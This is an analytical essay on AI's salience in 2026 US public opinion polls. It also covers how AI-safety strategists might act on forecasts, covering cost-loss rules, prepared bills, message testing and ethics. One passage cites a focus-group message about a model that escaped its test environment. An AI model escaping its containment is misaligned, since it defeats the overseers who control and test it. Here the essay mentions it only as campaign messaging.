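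Voters in such polls could rate as many issues as they liked, so a high percentage doesn't show that an issue mattered more to them than others. Hartig reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,119 adults in which 85% cited the economy, 84% living costs and 64% the Iran war, a total of 233%. The 30% of registered voters who called data centre construction extremely important in Gallup's poll therefore can't be compared with the 1% in its open-ended question.

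Although AI was a low priority for voters, 54% had an unfavourable opinion of it and 43% a favourable one in a Fox News poll. Independents (64% unfavourable) were slightly more negative than Democrats (61%). But voters were closely divided over which party would handle AI better. Someone who disliked AI and saw no difference between the parties on the issue would have had to choose a candidate on other grounds.

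The AP Voter Poll's size could make it very useful to a forecaster. If AI were on its list and only 1% chose it, that would still be about 800 people, enough to compare regions and age groups. Gallup's monthly sample is too small for that. But the AP survey covers only people who vote, and it comes too rarely to give early warning.

### Whether the shift happened

The shift in the March forecast had not happened by the end of September. Gallup put technology below 0.5% in July and at 1% in both August and September, an average of 0.7%. Even with the largest possible rounding error, the average would be under 1.2%, far short of 3%.

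Answers in other categories don't show a shift either. Over the same three months, 1%, 2% and 1% of Americans named unemployment. Even if all of them had been thinking of AI and Gallup had counted them under technology, that category would have averaged only 2%. The seven-point rise in workers' fear for their jobs therefore barely showed up in what Americans called the country's biggest problem.

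A shift in October would have required at least 7% of people to name AI, the same share that named war in the Middle East in September. The pre-election polls make that very unlikely. A shift in November would have required the October and November readings to total at least 8%. That is also unlikely, but the polls are weaker evidence against it because the lawsuit against AI companies and the statement calling Anthropic unsafe came after the vote.

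The election may have made it harder for AI to rise. *U.S. Satisfaction Drops to 18% as Republicans' Mood Sours* (Brenan, 2026) reports that Republicans became less satisfied with the country's direction after the midterms. Some of them may now tell Gallup that the main problem is the government, which 30% of Americans already named in September. Inflation, the other main competing answer, had reached a new high in YouGov's polling in October.

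The July forecast runs to the end of January 2027 and the September forecast to the end of March, so neither can be scored yet.

The one resolved forecast is weak evidence about whether the method works. The analyst gave a 4% chance of a shift within the half-year and none came, for a Brier score of 0.0016. A forecast of 29%, the rate implied by Metaculus, would have scored 0.084. But the probability of seeing no shift was 96% if the true chance of a shift was 4%, and still 71% if it was 29%, so the result favours the lower figure by a ratio of only about 1.35. Separating the two would take several more years like this one, or a set of forecasts for other issues.

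### Grading the signals

A signal can be graded "early" only if it comes before a shift. No shift had happened by September, so even signals that looked sensible can't get that grade, and the grades below are provisional.

| Signal | What it did | Grade | How hindsight could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry in polls | Stayed high all year; rose on some questions and not on others | Uninformative | After a shift, the question that rose would look like the obvious warning |
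| AI's share on Puck's list | 4% in June and July | Uninformative | A flat series looks reliable because there was nothing to miss |
| Leaders' statements | Surged from September 12 | Too soon to grade | People remember this burst and forget smaller ones |
| State AI bills | Introductions rose while enactments fell | Uninformative | An analyst could later cite whichever count fitted |
| Data centre disputes | Spread, and opposition grew | Uninformative so far | Anger about power bills could be relabelled as concern about AI |
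| White House accord | Came on September 29, after years of widespread worry | Late, compared with worry | If a shift followed, the accord might seem to have anticipated it |
| Gallup's technology figure | Moved from below 0.5% to 1% | Simultaneous by definition | The August reading could come to look like the start of a climb |

Gallup's figure is the one most likely to mislead someone looking back. It rose from nothing in July to 1% in August, but it had also been 1% in April and fallen back the next month. On September 30 the analyst had no way to tell the two readings apart. If AI reaches 3% in early 2027, a chart will make the August reading look like a missed warning.

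Worry, by contrast, gets a poor grade here partly because no shift had occurred by September. If Americans had begun to name AI in October, the same 27% of workers would have looked like persuasive early evidence that job fears had built up over the summer. The grade should depend on how often, across many issues and years, such a rise comes before a shift, which a single year of American polls can't show.

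The forecast also depends on its date. September 30 is a natural choice because it ends a quarter, but it also falls just after the year's most dramatic warnings. An analyst who had chosen August 31 would have seen a much calmer situation and given a forecast nearer 8%. Fixing the dates in January, before anyone knew when the news would come, would have avoided the suspicion that she picked the interesting ones.

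She can still protect the September forecast from this kind of rewriting. Before the next results arrive, she should write down that the leaders' statements count as a false alarm if Gallup's three-month average has not reached 3% by the March 2027 reading. She should also record now whether news coverage and searches stayed at twice their normal level until mid-November, because by March she will know which answer makes her forecast look better.

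## What safety strategists can do with a warning

On September 30, 2026, the analyst in the worked example estimated a 12% chance of a shift within six months. A strategist at an organisation that tries to reduce the dangers of AI might read her forecast and wonder whether to act on it. The answer depends largely on the resources an action would take. A 12% chance can be high enough to justify drafting a bill but too low to justify an advertising campaign.

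### When acting is worth the cost

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for such decisions. University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540 Mini-Lecture 8* gives the example of protecting rose bushes from frost. Covering them costs *C* whether or not frost comes. Leaving them uncovered costs *L* if it does, so with a probability of frost *p*, the average cost is *pL*. The gardener should cover them when *pL* is larger than *C*, or

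*p > C / L*

If preparing for a shift costs a tenth as much as the loss it would avoid, it is worth doing when the probability of a shift is above 10%. The estimate was 8% in July and 12% in September, so only the September estimate justifies preparing. But the analyst's range in September was 3% to 20%, so the strategist shouldn't treat that result as firm.

*L* is only the loss that the action would avoid. Suppose a bad AI law would do 50 units of damage, and having a better draft ready would cut the chance of the bad law from 60% to 40%. Then *L* is 10 rather than 50. This matters more for AI than for roses, because anyone who sets *L* to the full loss from human extinction can justify almost any expense at almost any probability.

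Suppose drafting a bill costs 0.2, a national campaign costs 6, and either would avoid a loss of 10 if the shift came. Drafting the bill is then worthwhile if the probability of a shift is above 2%, and the campaign only if it is above 60%. In the earlier calculation, one good signal raised the probability to 29%, which is enough to justify drafting the bill but not running the campaign.

The table extends this to 1,000 half-years with 80 shifts. The illustrative signal comes before 56 of the shifts and gives 138 false alarms. Stephenson (2025) similarly uses the base rate, the cost-loss ratio and the hit rate to derive the expected loss from repeated warnings of severe events.

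| What the strategist does | Total cost | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a bill ready all the time, at 0.2 per half-year | 200 | 800 | +600 |
| Drafts a bill only after the signal | 39 | 560 | +521 |
| Makes larger preparations all the time, at 1 per half-year | 1,000 | 800 | −200 |
| Makes larger preparations only after the signal | 194 | 560 | +366 |
| Runs a campaign after each signal, at 6 | 1,164 | 560 | −604 |

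The forecast is most useful for actions that take a moderate amount of resources. Drafting a bill takes so few that strategists would lose more than they save by waiting for the signal, while a campaign takes too many for this signal to justify it.

The strategist can also wait for better information. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the rule to that choice, which depends on how much the forecast will improve and what would be lost by waiting. On September 30, spending 1 to avoid a loss of 10 would gain 0.12 × 10 − 1, or 0.2 on average. By mid-November the analyst would know whether the burst of warnings had lasted, and her forecast would be either 17% or 4%. If the strategist acted only at 17%, he would gain 0.7 with a probability of 60%, or about 0.4 on average. Waiting is better if he could still finish in time.

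### Which actions keep their value

A campaign that runs six months too early mostly wastes its money, but a bill drafted six months too early can still be used when the shift comes. What matters for the bill is therefore the chance of a shift at any time while the draft is usable. At 8% per half-year, that chance is 39% over three years.

| Action | If the shift comes a year later than expected | Upkeep |
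|---|---|---|
| Draft law | Still usable | Revise it as the technology changes |
| Trained spokespeople | Still useful | Practise, and replace those who leave |
| Tested messages | Mostly usable | Retest after a major event |
| Contacts among legislators' staff | Still useful | Rebuild after elections |
| Advertising | Most of the effect has gone | Pay again |
| Mass mobilisation | Volunteers have tired or left | Recruit again |

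Testing messages is fairly cheap. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, budgets $52,750 for experiments in Britain and the United States, most of it for one researcher's salary. If the chance of a shift is 8% in each six-month period, results that stayed useful for only six months would have to be worth about $660,000 if a shift came to justify that cost, compared with about $134,000 for results that stayed useful for three years.

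Drafts also go out of date. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, points out that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or at a fixed amount of training compute, would by now have an unworkable demand. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) therefore recommends drafts in parts that governments can combine to suit the crisis. It advises settling the purpose and main obligations beforehand and relying on existing bodies for enforcement where possible.

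During the 2008 financial crisis, a prepared proposal helped shape a law. After Lehman Brothers failed that September, Congress took less than three weeks to pass the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a $700 billion rescue. According to gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the program's terms drew largely on a short proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before. Officials still had to improvise. They had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but first used it to buy shares in banks.

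Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 shows the risk of legislating in haste. After a series of attacks, the House of Commons passed the bill through all its stages in one day. The law banned certain types of dog, whether or not a particular dog had hurt anyone, and required courts to have a dog destroyed if they convicted its owner of keeping a banned type. Six years later, Parliament had to give the courts more discretion.

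Two laws can't prove that preparation produces better laws, and both of these passed quickly. The examples may also be skewed by selection, because people remember the drafts that governments adopted and forget the rest. Chatham House looked at the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, and concluded that attempts to build expertise and monitoring from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail. The inference is reasonable, but three well-known crises are a small sample. *When have warning shots led to international*, a review of past agreements, lists a ready solution as only one of several conditions, which also include clear evidence of the cause and governments whose interests align.

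### Whether to raise salience on purpose

Strategists disagree about whether to wait for public attention, create it or avoid it.

Those who would **prepare and wait** think nobody can predict when the event that matters will happen. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* urges every AI organisation to write a detailed plan for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update the plan twice a year. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) argues that Congress should have a law ready that would let the government shut down a dangerous system at once.

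Without such plans, the public may get a policy that sounds good but does harm. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* gives the example of strict limits on releasing models while companies continue to train them. Readers disagreed about whether this would do harm, because limits on release would also reduce the investment that pays for training. A crisis would leave little time to settle such disagreements. People may also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines companies responding to an AI-assisted bioweapon by asking for freedom to build a better pandemic-defence AI.

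People who want to **raise salience deliberately** doubt that well-drafted proposals can beat industry money while the public isn't looking. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder, argues that votes beat money only when an issue has the public's attention. It cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions in which average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect on what the government did.

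Campaigners can probably raise an issue's salience briefly. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial in which 2,573 people each read a real news article about a disruptive protest. They were more likely to name the environment as an important issue than 649 people who read nothing. But the readers were asked just after finishing the article, and in the 2017 experiment the effect of news stories on Twitter posts had vanished by the sixth day.

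Strategists who would **work quietly with officials** expect public attention to make policy worse. *Should AI safety be a mass movement* observes that bureaucrats handle dangers such as biological weapons and asteroids without popular demand, although asteroids, unlike AI, have no industry lobbying over them. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that once an AI issue is salient, decisions about it depend more on the public's mood about the economy or the president than on the merits of a policy. His example is the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to stop data centre construction, which he considers badly designed and almost certain to fail.

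Leicht would keep policies that need precision, such as rules for the most advanced models, away from public attention. For issues that will attract attention anyway, such as jobs, he would give politicians workable ideas beforehand. He also thinks companies that refuse every compromise push their critics to make AI a bigger public issue.

Recent events give his position some support. California and New York passed their safety laws for advanced models while AI's salience was still near zero. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs announced that the policy window was open and endorsed four California bills, including some the company had previously declined to support (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A strategist who had waited for a shift would have missed that opportunity and left it to companies with drafts of their own.

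But quiet work may produce only what industry will accept. Widespread redistribution after large job losses, for example, would need public pressure, as Leicht himself concedes.

### The case for stressing everyday harms

Anyone who decides to raise salience has to choose what to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend talking about harms that people can picture in their own lives, above all harms to jobs and children. The reasons they suggest are that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They took these explanations from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for AI.

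Their argument draws on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the four authors work. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, and 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

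To find receptive groups, the researchers showed people 15 pairs of opposing statements and asked where they stood between the two in each pair. They used software to combine related answers and sort people with similar views into 20 groups. They then looked for groups that worried about AI and were likely to vote, protest or sign petitions, and concentrated on two of them.

| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
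|---|---|---|
| Estimated size in the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Who they are | Highly educated, mostly in mid-level office jobs, keen users of AI | Fairly affluent, somewhat older, socially progressive |
| Main worry | Their own jobs and finances | Future generations and society |
| Typical political activity | Protests and other civic action | Voting and petitions |

Together they make up about a tenth of adults in those countries. If the share is similar in the United States, about three in ten of them would have to name AI to produce a shift on their own.

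In October 2025 the researchers also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

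This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show how many people any of them would move. Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled the mental health average well down. Without it the average was zero, meaning people picked the other two as best about as often as worst.

A British trial produced a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in 2026 Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and scored how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. Strategists can be fairly confident that extinction is a weak opening message for most people, but they should test the alternatives in their own country.

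The main objection is that attention to everyday harms may never extend to catastrophic ones. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about issues such as chatbots and suicide will lead to testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy came to be seen as a single issue, "the environment". But they accept that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which could satisfy the public without giving regulators wider powers.

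*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act in response. The death of a teenager, Molly Russell, drew attention to what social media showed children, and the government has since extended the resulting law to AI chatbots. This is good evidence that a law can expand beyond the harm that prompted it. But this law expanded from one kind of online harm to others, which is a much smaller step than extending a law on chatbots to cover the training of dangerous models.

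Psychological evidence doesn't settle the question either. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that reading about extinction didn't reduce people's concern about present harms, but the strategist needs to know whether reading about present harms increases concern about extinction. One way to connect the two is to present them in sequence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a message moving from jobs and children to a model that escaped its test environment, and then to catastrophe, worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. But these were small focus groups run by a consultancy, and they measured reactions to a message rather than later behaviour.

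### What can go wrong

**Acting on a false alarm** costs more in public than in private. If nobody notices an unused bill, its author loses only the time spent on it. A group that announces a turning point that never comes also loses credibility. Writing *R* for that extra loss, the rule becomes

*p > (C + R) / (L + R)*

If a campaign costs 6, the loss is 10 and *R* is 2, the threshold rises from 60% to 67%. The February 2020 essay warns that a group that acts on a false alarm could "poison the well" for others. Its author expects that fear of this will make most people act too late rather than too early.

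**Campaigners can easily mistake their own campaign for a shift in public concern** because they mostly meet people who came to hear them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 96% of 89 people who attended a Harvard talk on AI and extinction agreed afterwards that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but 93% had agreed beforehand. Online data can also reflect a campaign's own publicity. Trippenbach and colleagues trace the May 2023 peak in searches for "AI extinction" to the Center for AI Safety's statement.

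A group that advertises could choose half of its target cities at random, run its ads only there, and compare searches in those cities with searches in the rest. It should also record the dates of its campaigns alongside the analyst's data. Even a real rise in Gallup's figure could fade when the advertising stops, so a shift that depends on a campaign is weaker evidence that pressure on legislators will last.

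**Opponents can game visible indicators.** If a company knew strategists were counting bills, it could have friendly legislators introduce weak ones. It could time good news to dilute the worried share of searches, or pay for articles that changed the frame index. Campaigners could inflate the same measures with coordinated searches and copied petitions. Gallup's question is much harder to manipulate because Gallup chooses whom to call. To prevent gaming, an analyst can also keep her search terms and list of outlets private. Leaving a dated copy with someone outside the organisation stops her from quietly changing them later.

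Opponents can also discredit real public concern. Leicht thinks genuine popular opposition helped defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. He fears that if donors pay to build a movement, officials will dismiss even the people who would have objected anyway.

**Party polarisation** can keep a shift in concern from leading to legislation. If the shift came from Democrats alone, a federal bill would still need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Strategists should look for sponsors in both parties while the issue gets little attention, when few politicians have a public position to defend. They should also check the figures for each party before paying for a campaign, since advertisements that mainly please one side could widen the gap.

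### Preparation and manipulation

Planning to persuade people when they are frightened can look exploitative. Fear makes it harder to weigh evidence, and a strategist whose plan depends on a disaster has some reason to welcome one. In the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a reader suggests hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead of warning shots, but that hardly removes the discomfort if the window opens because people have died.

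Strategists can prepare for a disaster without wanting one, and Chatham House explicitly denies that crises are desirable. Preparation can also protect the public from decisions made in fear. Experts and opponents have time to criticise a bill that has been public for a year, whereas one improvised during a crisis may pass before anyone has read it closely.

This defence works only if the strategist is honest about his reasons and his evidence. He should be willing to publish the plan beforehand and make the same claims in a quiet month. By that standard, part of the advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is troubling. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that vivid stories, such as a teenager's suicide, lead people to think such events are more common than they may be, and recommend using them "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who knows a story misleads people about the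 size of a risk should give the numbers with it. If he wants audits mainly because he fears extinction, he should say that too.

Quiet work raises an ethical problem because it delays the public's say. Leicht admits that this troubles him, but replies that elected representatives may try to find a solution first and let voters judge the result. That fairly describes representative government. However, voters can judge only what they can see, and companies have far better access to private meetings than voters do.

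Emergency powers need the most care, since fear makes them easy to pass and officials may be slow to give them up. Chatham House recommends judicial limits and strict transparency for any such powers over AI. Drafters could also make the powers expire after about a year, so that legislators would have to vote again to keep them after the fear had faded.
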